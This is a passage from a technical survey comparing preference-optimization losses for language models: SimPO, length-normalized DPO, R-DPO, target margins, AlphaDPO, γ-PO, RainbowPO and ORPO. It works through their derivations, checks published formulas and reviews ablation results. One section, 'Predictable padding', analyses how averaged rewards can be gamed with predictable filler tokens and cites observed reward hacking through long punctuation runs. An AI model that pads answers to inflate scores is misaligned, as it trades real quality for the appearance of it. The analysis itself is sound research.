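with λ(x) as the shift. The term β/|y| doesn't cancel between answers of different lengths. At β = 2 and 200 tokens it is only 0.01, so SimPO's reward is a close approximation for ordinary answers. For very short ones it isn't. In the example with two answers of equal reward, this objective gives the one-token answer 0.45 and the two-token answer 0.55.

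### Judges who prefer long answers

Malladi justifies averaging by pointing out that language models label much preference data and tend to favor long answers, citing work in which some models' rewards grew linearly with length. Malladi therefore assumes that the labeling model's reward is |y| · r*(x,y), where r* is the length-independent quality that training should improve. Setting r* equal to the average log-likelihood and using r* as the reward in the Bradley-Terry formula gives SimPO's loss without the target margin.

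Malladi calls this derivation "hand-wavy", says that it works backwards from the known result, and warns that nothing guarantees that r* follows the Bradley-Terry model. That gap undermines the argument. If the judge compares answers by |y| · r*, the labels depend on the difference between those totals. In the reward-per-token model, |y| · r* = β log π(y|x) + b|y|, so the loss that fits the labels is

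−log σ( β log π_θ(y_w|x) − β log π_θ(y_l|x) + b(|y_w| − |y_l|) ).

This is the bare loss with an added length term. SimPO's loss would recover r* only if the judge compared answers by r* itself, and so had no length bias.

For example, suppose two answers of two and three tokens both have r* = 1. The judge's rewards are 2 and 3, so the longer answer wins 73% of the time. With γ = 0 and unlimited data, SimPO would learn to give the longer answer a reward 1 higher, although the two are equally good. Averaging removes an artificial advantage that short answers have in the summed score, but it can't remove a preference for length from the labels.

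### The averaging operator and length-normalized DPO

Grinsztajn, Flet-Berliac and colleagues (2024), in *Averaging log-likelihoods in direct alignment*, reach averaging from another direction. They observe that supervised fine-tuning normally averages its loss over tokens, while preference losses use sums. RRHF had already ranked answers by average log-likelihood in 2023, but they say it did so without a justification or a comparison with sums. To supply one, they define an operator F that turns a model π into

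π_F(y|x) = π(y|x)^(1/|y|) / Z_F(x).

This gives each answer a probability proportional to P, the geometric mean of its token probabilities. Their procedure applies F to the reference model, solves the usual KL-regularized problem with the averaged reference, and then inverts F to return to an ordinary language model. Equating the averaged solution with the averaged trained model gives

r(x,y) = (β/|y|) log( π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x) ) + β log Z(x),

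where Z(x) collects the three normalizing constants. They cancel within a pair, leaving length-normalized DPO:

L_LN-DPO = −log σ( (β/|y_w|) log[π_θ(y_w|x)/π_ref(y_w|x)] − (β/|y_l|) log[π_θ(y_l|x)/π_ref(y_l|x)] ).

Grinsztajn and colleagues make a slip in their formula for the inverse of F, which raises each probability to the power |y| and then rescales the results by a common factor. If the averaged model gives probability 1/2 to each of two answers with lengths one and two, the formula gives 1/2 and 1/4, or 2/3 and 1/3 after rescaling. The geometric means of 2/3 and 1/3 are 0.67 and 0.58, so applying F doesn't restore the equal probabilities. The constant c must go inside the power. Solving (c/2) + (c/2)² = 1 then gives probabilities of 0.618 and 0.382, as before. The slip doesn't affect the loss, because the derivation of the loss never uses the explicit inverse.

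Length-normalized DPO also has a reward-per-token objective, with −β · KL(π ‖ π_ref) in place of the entropy bonus. Its solution is

π(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp( |y| · (r(x,y) − b(x)) / β ).

If all rewards are equal, b equals that common reward and π equals π_ref. Length-normalized DPO therefore has no built-in preference for short answers beyond the reference model's own. SimPO's built-in preference for short answers comes from combining length normalization with a uniform reference.

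### The gradient of each token

SimPO's gradient on a pair is

∇L_SimPO = −β · s · [ (1/|y_w|) ∇log π_θ(y_w|x) − (1/|y_l|) ∇log π_θ(y_l|x) ],

with s = σ( r_SimPO(x,y_l) − r_SimPO(x,y_w) + γ ). The factor s is large when the model ranks the pair wrongly, as in DPO. The difference is that every token of an answer has a weight of βs/|y|, so the weights over a whole answer add up to βs whatever its length. In DPO each token has the same weight, and a 400-token answer has four times the total weight of a 100-token one. Meng and colleagues argue that long answers consequently dominate DPO's training. SimPO has the opposite imbalance at the level of tokens. If a pair contains answers of 400 and 100 tokens, each token of the shorter answer has four times the weight.

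Dividing by length also explains why SimPO's β looks large. Meng and colleagues recommend values between 2 and 2.5, while DPO commonly uses 0.01 to 0.1. For a 200-token answer, β = 2 amounts to 0.01 per unit of summed log-likelihood, and for a 20-token answer it amounts to 0.1.

Grinsztajn and colleagues' experiment shows a similar conversion. They trained Llama 2 7B to summarize Reddit posts with DPO and with IPO, a variant that uses a squared loss, each with and without averaging. They write that the best β for the averaged methods is ten times the original, but the settings they list differ by a factor of thirty, from 0.1 to 3 for DPO and from 0.01 to 0.3 for IPO. Thirty is more plausible. For a 40-token summary, β = 3 is equivalent to 0.075 per unit of summed log-likelihood, close to ordinary DPO's best value of 0.1.

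Averaging also removes an easy way to lower the loss without learning anything about quality. Suppose a training step raises the log-probability of every token by 0.1 in both answers, and the preferred answer has 300 tokens and the rejected one 200. The gap between the sums increases by 10, but the gap between the averages doesn't change. When preferred answers are usually longer, a model can therefore reduce a loss based on sums by becoming more confident about text in general. DPO has the same weakness, because the reference model corrects for the gap at the start of training, but later per-token changes still add up in proportion to length.

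### Removing normalization from SimPO

In 2024, Meng and colleagues tested length normalization by removing it in two Mistral 7B setups, Base and Instruct. These were part of a comparison that also included both setups for Llama 3 8B. In the Base setups, they fine-tuned a pretrained model and then trained it on UltraFeedback. In the Instruct setups, they started from a published instruction-tuned model, sampled five answers from it for each UltraFeedback prompt, and paired the answers that a reward model scored highest and lowest.

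| Setup | Length-controlled win rate, SimPO | Win rate without normalization | Change in length without it, AlpacaEval 2 | Change in length without it, Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-Base | 21.5 | 11.9 | +26% | +22% |
| Mistral-Instruct | 32.1 | 19.1 | −6% | +26% |

Without normalization, both models scored below DPO, which reached 15.1 and 26.8. Meng and colleagues found long, repetitive passages in the answers. But length alone can't explain the lower scores, because on AlpacaEval 2 the Mistral-Instruct model produced slightly shorter answers without normalization and still lost 13 points.

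This ablation is sensitive to β, because dropping the division while keeping β fixed multiplies the reward by the length of the answer. Poor tuning probably isn't the main cause, though, because Liu and colleagues got a similar win rate (12.8, compared with 11.9 here) when they tuned β for the bare loss on another Mistral 7B model trained on UltraFeedback.

Meng and colleagues also measured the Spearman correlation, which compares rankings and runs from −1 to 1, between average log-likelihood and length on held-out answers. It was 0.82 without normalization, 0.59 for DPO and 0.34 for SimPO. The starting model's correlation was similar to SimPO's, so a moderate positive value is normal, probably because tokens late in a long answer have more context and are easier to predict. The order of the three methods fits the account of the gradient. Without normalization, the loss rewards general confidence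 on long text and starts with a large gap to close. DPO removes the starting gap, and SimPO removes both the gap and the incentive for general confidence on long text.

On the training pairs, SimPO on average gave the preferred answer the higher log-likelihood per token, whatever the difference in length. The model trained without normalization did so when the preferred answer was longer, but it tended to rank the pair wrongly when the preferred answer was shorter. The comparison is somewhat unfair to that model, because Meng and colleagues scored all the models by average log-likelihood, which only SimPO had trained on. Still, the result agrees with the earlier example, in which a shorter preferred answer starts so far ahead in summed log-likelihood that the pair hardly affects training.

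### The length of generated answers

None of these measurements shows how long SimPO's own answers will be. Meng and colleagues report each method's average answer length on AlpacaEval 2, and the table below divides that length by the starting model's.

| Method | Score in the loss | Mistral-Base | Mistral-Instruct | Llama-3-Base | Llama-3-Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | Sum, relative to reference | 1.62 | 1.08 | 1.46 | 0.98 |
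| CPO | Sum | 2.00 | 1.94 | 2.31 | 1.13 |
| SLiC-HF | Sum | 1.67 | 1.25 | 1.42 | 1.03 |
| RRHF | Average | 1.78 | 1.15 | 1.10 | 0.94 |
| ORPO | Odds of the average | 1.61 | 1.21 | 1.50 | 0.98 |
| SimPO | Average | 2.04 | 1.31 | 1.66 | 0.95 |

SimPO's answers are 26% longer than DPO's on Mistral-Base, 21% longer on Mistral-Instruct and 13% longer on Llama-3-Base, but 3% shorter on Llama-3-Instruct. When Meng and colleagues later relabelled the Llama-3-Instruct data with a stronger reward model, SimPO's answers were 11% shorter than DPO's.

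On Mistral-Base, SimPO doubled the length of the starting model's answers. The most likely cause is the training data. Meng and colleagues note a strong length bias in the preference data for that setup, while in Mistral-Instruct the preferred and rejected answers have similar lengths. Even if the loss does not favor longer answers, a model will still learn to write them when the preferred answers in its training data are usually longer.

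RRHF and SLiC-HF are useful to compare because both combine a ranking loss with a supervised term, but only RRHF averages the log-likelihood. RRHF's answers are longer than SLiC-HF's on Mistral-Base and shorter in the other three setups. Averaging therefore seems to keep answers shorter than summing without a reference model does, but not reliably shorter than DPO does.

The table can't isolate the effect of averaging, because the methods differ in other ways too. *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur* (2026) is a controlled comparison that separates supervised training from preference training and gives every method the same tuning parameter. In its experiments on instruction-following and math tasks, the exact score in the loss was not the main difference between the algorithms. This is another reason to trust the ablation, which changes one part of SimPO, more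 than comparisons between whole methods.

Meng and colleagues conclude that SimPO exploits length only minimally, but two of the statements behind this conclusion don't match their tables. They say that SimPO's responses on Arena-Hard are around 5% longer than DPO's. In the tables, SimPO's responses are 11%, 4% and 25% longer in three setups and 5% shorter in the fourth. They also say that SimPO's length-controlled win rate is consistently higher than its raw win rate, which would mean that its score doesn't depend on long answers. On Mistral-Instruct, the length-controlled rate is lower, at 32.1 compared with 34.8. DPO's length-controlled rate is higher than its raw rate in all four setups, so this test doesn't favor SimPO over DPO.

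The distinction matters because model judges give longer answers higher scores. *Rainbow PO* (Zhao, Winata and colleagues, 2024) cites a study of 13-billion-parameter models in which win rates had a correlation of 0.96 with the number of unique tokens in an answer. SimPO's gains remain after AlpacaEval's statistical adjustment for length, but its answers are longer in most setups, so users can't rely on normalization for brevity.

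### Predictable padding

Adding predictable tokens to a response can raise its average log-likelihood, even though it lowers the sum. If a response has ten tokens with an average log-probability of −1.0, adding ten more at −0.2 each lowers the sum from −10 to −12 but raises the average to −0.6. At β = 2, SimPO's reward therefore rises from −2.0 to −1.2. A token raises the average whenever its log-probability is above the current average, which at −1.0 means a probability above about 37%. Tokens in stock phrases, restatements of the question and repeated punctuation easily exceed this threshold.

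A program can exploit the loophole most directly by searching for high-scoring answers, for instance by sampling many and keeping the best. SimPO's offline training is less exposed because its pairs are fixed, so the model is never scored on an answer it padded itself. But training can still lower the loss by making the predictable parts of a preferred answer more predictable, until those tokens reach probability 1.

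Grinsztajn and colleagues saw a similar pattern. Their averaged methods at first produced shorter summaries than the original methods did, then longer ones at the end of the second pass through the data. Many of the late summaries ended in long runs of punctuation. They call this reward hacking and say it was more pronounced with averaging, although the longest run of question and exclamation marks among their printed examples came from ordinary DPO.

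Results from length-normalized DPO are weak evidence for the loophole in SimPO, because that method averages the log-ratio to the reference model. A token that is equally predictable under both models has a log-ratio of zero, so padding pulls the average towards zero, which raises a negative reward and lowers a positive one. SimPO has no reference model to offset the likelihood of predictable text, so its loophole is wider.

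Grinsztajn and colleagues plotted reward against length for the first one and a half of two training passes. Over that period, the averaged methods achieved higher rewards than the others for summaries of the same length. A reward model supplied both the training labels and the final scores, so the result is weak evidence of what human readers would prefer.

### Explicit length penalties

A more direct way to control length is to charge for it. R-DPO, which Park, Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2024, subtracts α|y| from the reward in the KL-regularized objective. The optimal model is then proportional to π_ref(y|x) · exp((r(x,y) − α|y|)/β). Solving for the reward and substituting into the Bradley-Terry model gives

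L_R-DPO = −log σ( β log[π_θ(y_w|x)/π_ref(y_w|x)] − β log[π_θ(y_l|x)/π_ref(y_l|x)] + α|y_w| − α|y_l| ).

The penalty puts a plus sign on the preferred answer's length because the length term accounts for part of the judge's choice. If the longer answer won, its length explains some of the win, so the model's likelihoods have to change less. If the shorter answer won despite its length, they have to change more. Zhao, Winata and colleagues write the penalized reward as the log-ratio minus α|y|. Maximizing this reward discourages length, but substituting it directly for DPO's implicit reward in the loss would reverse the sign and train the model to write longer answers.

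R-DPO is equivalent to DPO with a reference model that multiplies an answer's probability by e^(−α/β) for every token. At its optimum, SimPO also applies a penalty per token, but the requirement that probabilities sum to one determines the size of that penalty separately for each prompt. Zhao, Winata and colleagues similarly say that maximizing a normalized reward is equivalent to maximizing a penalized one with a suitable α, which may depend on the prompt. Malladi instead relates R-DPO to discounting, though discounting gives later tokens less weight, while R-DPO penalizes every token equally.

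In Meng and colleagues' 2024 comparison, R-DPO shortened DPO's answers on AlpacaEval 2 by 10% on Mistral-Base and by 1% to 4% in the other setups. Its length-controlled win rate was 2.3 points above DPO's on Mistral-Base and within a point of it elsewhere. These effects are modest for such a strong penalty. With α = 0.05, the smallest value they tried, a difference of 100 tokens shifts the quantity inside the σ by 5, so a pair whose preferred answer is 100 tokens longer has almost no loss at the start of training.

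Length-normalized DPO had less consistent results in the same setups. On Mistral-Base, where the data favor long answers, normalization raised DPO's length-controlled win rate from 15.1 to 21.0, nearly the same as SimPO's 21.5. Most of SimPO's advantage over DPO there may come from averaging rather than from dropping the reference model. On Mistral-Instruct, normalization lowered DPO's rate from 26.8 to 21.7.

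Meng and colleagues suggest that DPO gains little from length normalization because its reference model already supplies a margin for each pair. That might explain the lack of a benefit, but not a loss of five points. If both answers in a pair have length L, length-normalized DPO is DPO with β/L in place of β. When the lengths within pairs are similar, the two methods should therefore perform about equally well once β is well tuned. But normalization still gives pairs of short answers a higher effective β than pairs of long ones. Either this variation hurts performance or β needed more tuning.

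Zhao, Winata and colleagues report a more consistent effect on length with Llama 3 8B Instruct. Length-normalized DPO gave shorter answers on average than DPO, regardless of β. They kept normalization in their own method, which combines the most effective parts of earlier ones. Unlike SimPO, their method keeps a reference model, which they combine with a margin.

More recent work uses normalized likelihoods to counter likelihood displacement, in which the preferred answer becomes less probable during training. Averaging alone can't prevent this because SimPO's loss, like the bare loss, depends only on the difference between the two answers' rewards. *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization*, also from 2026, examines adding a term that maintains the total length-normalized probability of the preferred and rejected answers. With this term, the model can still move probability from the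 rejected answer to the preferred one, but it is penalized for lowering both.

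## SimPO's target margin

The target margin γ is the one part of SimPO's loss not yet explained. If d is the difference between the two length-normalized rewards, r_SimPO(x,y_w) − r_SimPO(x,y_l), then the full loss on a pair is

L_SimPO = −log σ(d − γ).

The model ranks a pair correctly when d is positive. But with a margin γ, the loss at d = γ is still log 2, the same as the loss at d = 0 without a margin. The pair's gradient is proportional to σ(γ − d), so the margin makes the gradient larger at any given d, and the pair keeps affecting training for longer.

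| Reward difference d | Weight at γ = 0 | Weight at γ = 1 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| −3 (badly misranked) | 0.95 | 0.98 | 1.03 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.73 | 1.46 |
| 1 | 0.27 | 0.50 | 1.86 |
| 3 (clearly correct) | 0.05 | 0.12 | 2.51 |

A badly misranked pair already has nearly the maximum weight, so the margin hardly affects it. The margin can multiply the weight of a correctly ranked pair by up to e^γ, or about 2.7 at γ = 1. It therefore mainly shifts weight towards pairs that the model already ranks correctly.

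The weight never reaches zero, so SimPO keeps training on a pair even after its reward gap exceeds γ. SLiC-HF stops training on a pair once the gap in summed log-likelihood exceeds the margin, because its loss is then exactly zero.

Meng and colleagues recommend a γ between 0.5 and 1.5. At β = 2 and γ = 1, a pair reaches d = γ when the preferred answer's average per-token log-likelihood is 0.5 above the rejected answer's, which makes the geometric mean of its token probabilities about 65% higher.

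### The margin and the reference offset

In SimPO's loss, the target margin γ replaces DPO's offset m, which varies between pairs and is negative when the reference model gives the rejected answer a higher probability. γ is positive for every pair, so to meet the margin, the preferred answer must become more likely per token than the rejected one, even if it started out much less likely.

Çağatan and Akgün consider the two closely related because the batch averages stayed within a narrow range in their DPO run, which used Pythia 1B, a small open model. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024) plotted the same quantity over training in *AlphaDPO*, but they took its random fluctuations to suggest that the reference model can't distinguish preferred answers from rejected ones. However, the reference model is frozen, so its gap on any given pair never changes, and a curve over training steps mostly shows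 which pairs fell into each batch.

Çağatan and Akgün acknowledge that a fixed margin can't adapt to individual pairs. They suggest that a reference model may set smaller margins for easy examples and larger ones for hard examples. If "easy" means that the reference model already ranks the pair correctly, the formula for m instead gives easy pairs the larger margins. In the earlier example, the reference model gave the rejected answer the higher likelihood, and m was −1. Swapping the two log-likelihoods makes the pair easy and raises m to +1.

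Wu and colleagues also try to derive γ from a reference model. They describe SimPO as DPO with a uniform reference U, which makes γ equal to β(log U(y_w|x) − log U(y_l|x)). This difference is zero if U is uniform over answers, because both answers then have the same probability. With length normalization, it is also zero if U is uniform over tokens, because every answer then has the same average log-likelihood. They reply that the two answers differ because a reward model scored one higher, but those scores are not part of U.

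A reference model that produced a positive constant would have to know the labels. In *RainbowPO*, Zhao, Winata and colleagues assume such a model, π_γ, which favors the preferred answer by the same amount in every pair:

π_γ(y_w|x)^(1/|y_w|) / π_γ(y_l|x)^(1/|y_l|) = exp(γ/β).

The paper prints exp(γ) on the right-hand side, but its rewritten SimPO loss requires exp(γ/β). A model in which every preferred answer leads by exactly γ can exist if each prompt has only one pair. It can't exist with three ranked answers A, B and C, because if A leads B by γ and B leads C by γ, then A leads C by 2γ. It also can't exist if two raters disagree about the same pair, since each answer would have to lead the other.

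### What the margin does to the probability model

Meng and colleagues introduce γ by changing the Bradley-Terry formula to

p(y_w beats y_l | x) = σ(d − γ).

The same formula gives the opposite result a probability of σ(−d − γ). The two probabilities add up to less than 1 for any positive γ. If two answers are equally good (d = 0) and γ = 1, each wins with probability 0.27, for a total of 0.54.

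Statisticians use this formula for comparisons that allow ties, where the missing 0.46 would be the probability of a tie. But SimPO's training pairs contain no ties, and fitting the tie model to them would give γ = 0. Raising γ increases the loss on every pair at any given d, so γ has to be chosen rather than learned by minimizing the loss.

The margin also distorts the strength of preference that the reward expresses. Suppose 75% of raters prefer answer A to answer B. The average loss over their labels is

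−0.75 log σ(d − γ) − 0.25 log σ(−d − γ),

where d is now A's reward minus B's. At γ = 0 the minimum is at d = log 3 ≈ 1.10, and σ(1.10) recovers the 75%. At γ = 1 the minimum is at d ≈ 1.78, which corresponds to 86% under the ordinary Bradley-Terry formula. The same calculation for other levels of agreement gives the following.

| Raters who prefer A | Fitted gap, γ = 0 | Fitted gap, γ = 1 | Agreement implied by the gap at γ = 1 |
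|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 0 | 50% |
| 60% | 0.41 | 0.73 | 68% |
| 75% | 1.10 | 1.78 | 86% |
| 90% | 2.20 | 3.10 | 96% |

The answers stay in the same order, but the gaps between their rewards are too large by different proportions, so rescaling the reward can't correct them. If each pair has only one label, no such optimum exists, with or without a margin, and γ only affects how strongly training pushes d upwards.

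In a footnote, Meng and colleagues say that Bradley-Terry models call this margin a "home advantage". The comparison doesn't hold. In a sports league, the model for a home advantage h is

p(home team wins) = σ(r_home − r_away + h),

and the away team wins with probability σ(r_away − r_home − h). These add up to 1 because everyone knows before the match which team is at home. SimPO subtracts γ from whichever answer won. As Zhao, Winata and colleagues observe, this gives the home advantage to the losing answer, which nobody can identify until the judge has decided.

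Swapping the labels of a pair changes the sign of a true home advantage, or of a term for a judge's bias towards the answer shown first. DPO's offset and R-DPO's length term also change sign, so both losses remain proper probability models. The margin γ stays the same after the swap, so SimPO's loss is not a proper probability model.

Meng and colleagues also justify γ by pointing to classification, where a larger margin between classes often helps a model generalize to new examples. This justification doesn't depend on probabilities. On this view, γ is a feature of the training procedure, and experiments have to show whether it helps.

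### Experiments with a fixed margin

In their 2024 ablation, Meng and colleagues set γ to zero in two Mistral 7B setups.

| Benchmark | Mistral-Base, SimPO | Mistral-Base, γ = 0 | Mistral-Instruct, SimPO | Mistral-Instruct, γ = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | 21.5 | 16.8 | 32.1 | 30.9 |
| AlpacaEval 2, raw | 20.8 | 14.3 | 34.8 | 34.2 |
| Arena-Hard | 16.6 | 11.7 | 21.0 | 20.5 |

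The margin raised SimPO's length-controlled win rate by about five points on Mistral-Base but only about one on Mistral-Instruct. Even without it, SimPO's win rates were above DPO's, and removing length normalization lowered them much more than removing the margin did. The effect also varied by model when Wu and colleagues removed the constant γ from their own method. The length-controlled win rate fell from 58.7 to 51.2 on Llama 3 8B Instruct, but only from 32.3 to 31.9 on Mistral-Instruct.

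These ablations may overstate the value of the margin if β stayed the same. Like a larger margin, a lower β keeps weight on correctly ranked pairs, because a given gap in average log-likelihood then produces a smaller d. Retuning β at γ = 0 could therefore recover part of the lost performance.

Meng and colleagues also varied γ and measured reward accuracy, the share of held-out pairs in which the preferred answer has the higher reward. Accuracy rose with γ, but the win rate on AlpacaEval 2 rose at first and then fell. Liu and colleagues also found, with the bare loss, that ranking accuracy and the quality of generated text did not always improve together.

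Larger margins probably contributed to the later decline by lowering the average likelihood of the preferred answers. The model can meet a larger margin by making both answers less likely, provided the rejected one falls faster (likelihood displacement). Meng and colleagues suggest a trade-off between approximating the true rewards and keeping likelihoods well calibrated. But the 75% example suggests that a larger γ improves only the order of the rewards, without bringing their values closer to the true ones.

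The best margin also depends on the learning rate. Çağatan and Akgün trained Pythia 1B with SimPO on summaries of Reddit posts. At a learning rate of 10⁻⁶, which works for DPO, every value of γ from 0 to 2 led to over-optimization, and larger margins made it worse. At 2 × 10⁻⁷, SimPO did much better, and they report that a suitable margin helped. They ran each configuration once on a small model, so their results are better evidence that the margin and learning rate interact than that any particular setting is best.

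### Margins that adapt to each pair

Several later methods replace the constant with a margin for each pair, but they disagree about which pairs should get the larger ones.

| Method | Margin or offset | Larger for |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | m | Pairs the reference model already ranks correctly |
| SimPO | γ | No pair in particular |
| AlphaDPO | γ + αM* | Pairs on which training has made most progress |
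| γ-PO | γ_i | Pairs with a large reward difference at present |
| MADPO | Set through weights on the DPO loss | Pairs that are hard according to a reward model |
| RainbowPO's mixing | αm̄ + (1 − α)γ | Pairs the reference model already ranks correctly |

**AlphaDPO.** Wu and colleagues start from M, the difference between DPO's implicit rewards for the two answers, which measures how far training has moved the pair in the right direction. They subtract the dataset's mean and divide by its standard deviation to get M*, and use the loss

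L_AlphaDPO = −log σ( d − sg[γ + αM*] ).

The stop-gradient operator sg makes each update treat the margin as a constant. Without it, the model could lower the loss by shrinking its own margin, that is, by making the preferred answer less likely relative to the rejected one. This probably explains why removing the operator reduced the win rate on Llama 3 from 58.7 to 2.7. Setting α to zero gives SimPO, while any other value brings back the reference model and the extra computation it requires.

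AlphaDPO's formula does not align with DPO at α = 1, although Wu and colleagues say it does. Before normalization, M equals β times the trained model's log-likelihood gap, minus m. At α = 1 the trained model's gap cancels, which leaves only m − γ inside the σ and nothing to train. In DPO, m enters with a minus sign. AlphaDPO's margin is therefore smaller where the reference model favors the preferred answer, whereas DPO's is larger.

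Their ablation tests this direction directly. With a margin that grows when the reference model favors the preferred answer, as in DPO, the length-controlled win rate was 56.3% on Llama 3 and 28.6% on Mistral. Reversing the sign left the Llama 3 result unchanged and raised the Mistral result to 32.2%. SimPO scored 55.6% on Llama 3 and 30.2% on Mistral.

**γ-PO.** Sun, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Preference Optimization via Dynamic Target Margins*, compute the margins by a small optimization at each training step. They choose each γ_i to minimize

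−log σ(d_i − γ_i) + τ · KL(p ‖ uniform), where p_i = γ_i / Σ_j γ_j.

The printed formula puts the KL term inside the minus sign, which would reward unequal margins, but according to the accompanying text, the term should keep them nearly uniform. The first term alone would drive every margin to minus infinity, because lowering a margin always lowers the loss. The KL term constrains only the margins' relative sizes, so something else must keep their total steady.

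Raising γ_i slightly increases the loss at a rate of σ(γ_i − d_i). At γ = 1, that rate is 0.73 for a pair with d = 0 and 0.12 for a pair with d = 3. With the total margin fixed, moving some margin from the first pair to the second therefore lowers the total loss. Sun and colleagues' plots are consistent with this, since the margin rises along an S-shaped curve as the reward difference grows.

They want this behavior because most pairs in their data have reward differences near zero, and they regard such pairs as ambiguous and possibly mislabeled. But the difference is computed from the model being trained, so a small one may mean either that the label is doubtful or that the model hasn't learned the preference yet.

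Lower margins also give little protection against clearly wrong labels. If a flipped label produces d = −3, lowering γ from 1 to 0.5 reduces the pair's weight only from 0.98 to 0.97. Sun and colleagues tested this by randomly flipping labels in the Mistral data. With 20% of the labels flipped, γ-PO still had a higher length-controlled win rate than SimPO, but it was no more robust. Its win rate fell by 5.3 points, from 31.2 to 25.9, and SimPO's fell by 4.8, from 29.3 to 24.5.

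Sun and colleagues also prove an approximate link to label smoothing, which treats each label as wrong with some probability ε. They conclude that γ-PO smooths the labels of ambiguous pairs more. In their formula, however, ε has the same sign as the change in the margin whenever the model ranks the pair correctly. γ-PO lowers the margin of ambiguous pairs, so ε is negative for those the model ranks correctly, and an error rate can't be negative. The proof also equates the values of the two losses but not their gradients, which differ because label smoothing weakens the push on a correctly ranked pair, while a larger margin strengthens it.

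**MADPO.** *Margin Adaptive DPO* (2025) treats hard pairs in the opposite way from γ-PO, raising the effective margin for them and lowering it for easy pairs. It trains a separate reward model to estimate how far apart the two answers are, then uses the estimates to weight the DPO loss on each pair. This makes sense if hard pairs carry more information than noise, which depends on the dataset. The separate reward model also avoids γ-PO's reliance on the trained model's own confidence, but it makes the method more complex than DPO.

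For AlphaDPO and γ-PO, the length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2 compare with each paper's own SimPO runs as follows.

| Model | SimPO → AlphaDPO | SimPO → γ-PO |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B Instruct, original labels | 43.8 → 46.6 | – |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct, stronger reward model | 55.6 → 58.7 | 54.3 → 55.4 |
| Mistral 7B Instruct | 30.2 → 32.3 | 29.3 → 31.2 |
| Gemma 2 9B Instruct | 72.4 → 73.4 | 70.9 → 72.0 |
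| Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct | – | 33.3 → 39.0 |

Apart from the Qwen result, the gains are between one and about three points, similar to the differences between runs of SimPO. Meng and colleagues reported 32.1 for SimPO on Mistral-Instruct, about the same as AlphaDPO's 32.3 and higher than γ-PO's 31.2. Sun and colleagues note that AlpacaEval scores vary with the version of the evaluation software. Their gains on Arena-Hard were larger, from 2.2 to 6.7 points. Their headline improvement of 4.4% is relative to the best competing scores, not a gain in percentage points.

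### Mixing the margin with a reference model

Zhao, Winata and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B Instruct and found that a fixed margin didn't help when the reference model stayed in the loss. Adding γ to DPO changed the length-controlled win rate from 41.9 to 41.7, and adding it to length-normalized DPO lowered it from 44.3 to 42.8. They conclude that the margin in SimPO substitutes for a reference model, represented by π_γ.

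This led them to combine the two references in proportions set by α, a number between 0 and 1:

π_mix(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x)^α · π_γ(y|x)^(1−α).

Using π_mix as the reference in length-normalized DPO gives

L_mix = −log σ( d − αm̄ − (1 − α)γ ),

where m̄ is DPO's offset computed from average log-likelihoods. The margin for each pair is thus a weighted average of the reference offset and the constant. SimPO is the case α = 0, and length-normalized DPO is the case α = 1. The formula is usable even where no model π_γ could exist, because the loss needs only the number γ.

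Mixing raised length-normalized DPO's win rate from 44.3 to 47.5 with GPT-4 as the judge, but only from 61.4 to 61.9 with Llama 3 70B. Without length normalization, mixing lowered DPO's win rate from 41.9 to 40.2 under GPT-4 and raised it from 57.8 to 60.7 under Llama. The full RainbowPO method also scales the loss according to the reference model's uncertainty about each pair. Removing mixing from the full method lowered the GPT-4 score from 51.7 to 50.5 but raised the Llama score from 63.9 to 64.6. Zhao, Winata and colleagues tuned γ and α and evaluated only on AlpacaEval 2, so even the gain under GPT-4 may partly reflect tuning to that benchmark.

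## ORPO's odds ratio and supervised term

ORPO has no target margin. It compares the two answers by their odds and adds a supervised term on the preferred one, so a single round of training teaches a pretrained model both how to answer and which answers to avoid. Hong and colleagues start from the average log-likelihood, as SimPO does, and define

P(y|x) = exp( (1/|y|) log π_θ(y|x) ), odds(y|x) = P(y|x) / (1 − P(y|x)).

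P is the geometric mean of the answer's token probabilities. The loss on a pair is

L_ORPO = −log P(y_w|x) − λ log σ( log odds(y_w|x) − log odds(y_l|x) ).

The first part of ORPO's loss is the supervised term. The second, which I'll call the odds term, is weighted by λ, which Hong and colleagues set between 0.1 and 0.25 for their main models. In *RainbowPO*, Zhao and colleagues liken ORPO to CPO, but unlike CPO, ORPO averages log-likelihoods in both terms, so λ directly controls the balance between them.

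### What the odds refer to

Suppose an answer has 100 tokens, each with probability 0.6. The model produces the whole answer with probability 0.6^100, about 6.5 × 10⁻²³, and the true odds of producing it are almost identical. But ORPO computes its odds from P, the geometric mean of the token probabilities, which is 0.6, so its odds are 0.6/0.4 = 1.5.

Because P is the geometric mean of the answer's token probabilities, odds of 1.5 mean that the model is 1.5 times as likely to produce a typical token of the answer as all the alternatives at that position combined. Hong and colleagues explain odds of k as meaning that the model is k times more likely to generate the answer than not to, which would be right if P were the probability of the whole answer.

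Without averaging, using odds instead of probabilities would make almost no difference. The probability π of a whole answer is so small that 1 − π is almost exactly 1, so the odds term would reduce to the bare loss with β = 1.

### The implied reward and policy

The odds term is an ordinary Bradley-Terry loss with the implicit reward log(P/(1−P)). Unlike SimPO's loss with a margin, it gives the two possible outcomes of a comparison probabilities that add up to 1. If training on this term alone succeeds completely, then

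r(x,y) = log( P(y|x)/(1 − P(y|x)) ) + c(x),

where c(x) is a shift that depends only on the prompt. Solving for P gives σ(r − c), and raising this to the power |y| gives the policy:

π(y|x) = σ( r(x,y) − c(x) )^|y|.

If answers have a maximum length, exactly one value of c makes these probabilities sum to one, as with SimPO. The odds reward can therefore also represent any reward function up to a shift.

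When P is small, 1 − P is close to 1, so the reward is approximately log P, which is SimPO's reward with β = 1, and the loss matches SimPO's with γ = 0. The two rewards differ by only 0.05 at P = 0.05 but by 0.92 at P = 0.6, and the difference grows without limit as P approaches 1. Raising P from 0.9 to 0.99 adds 2.4 to the odds reward but only 0.1 to log P.

This makes the ideal policy flatter than SimPO's. In the earlier example of three answers with rewards 0, 1 and 2, the entropy bonus at α = 1 gave probabilities of 0.09, 0.24 and 0.67. If each answer is one token long, SimPO's reward at β = 1 gives the same probabilities, while the odds reward gives 0.14, 0.31 and 0.55. The odds reward is flatter because an answer that is already likely needs only a small increase in probability to gain a point of reward. Equal rewards still imply equal values of P, so ORPO's odds term has the same built-in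 preference for short answers as SimPO.

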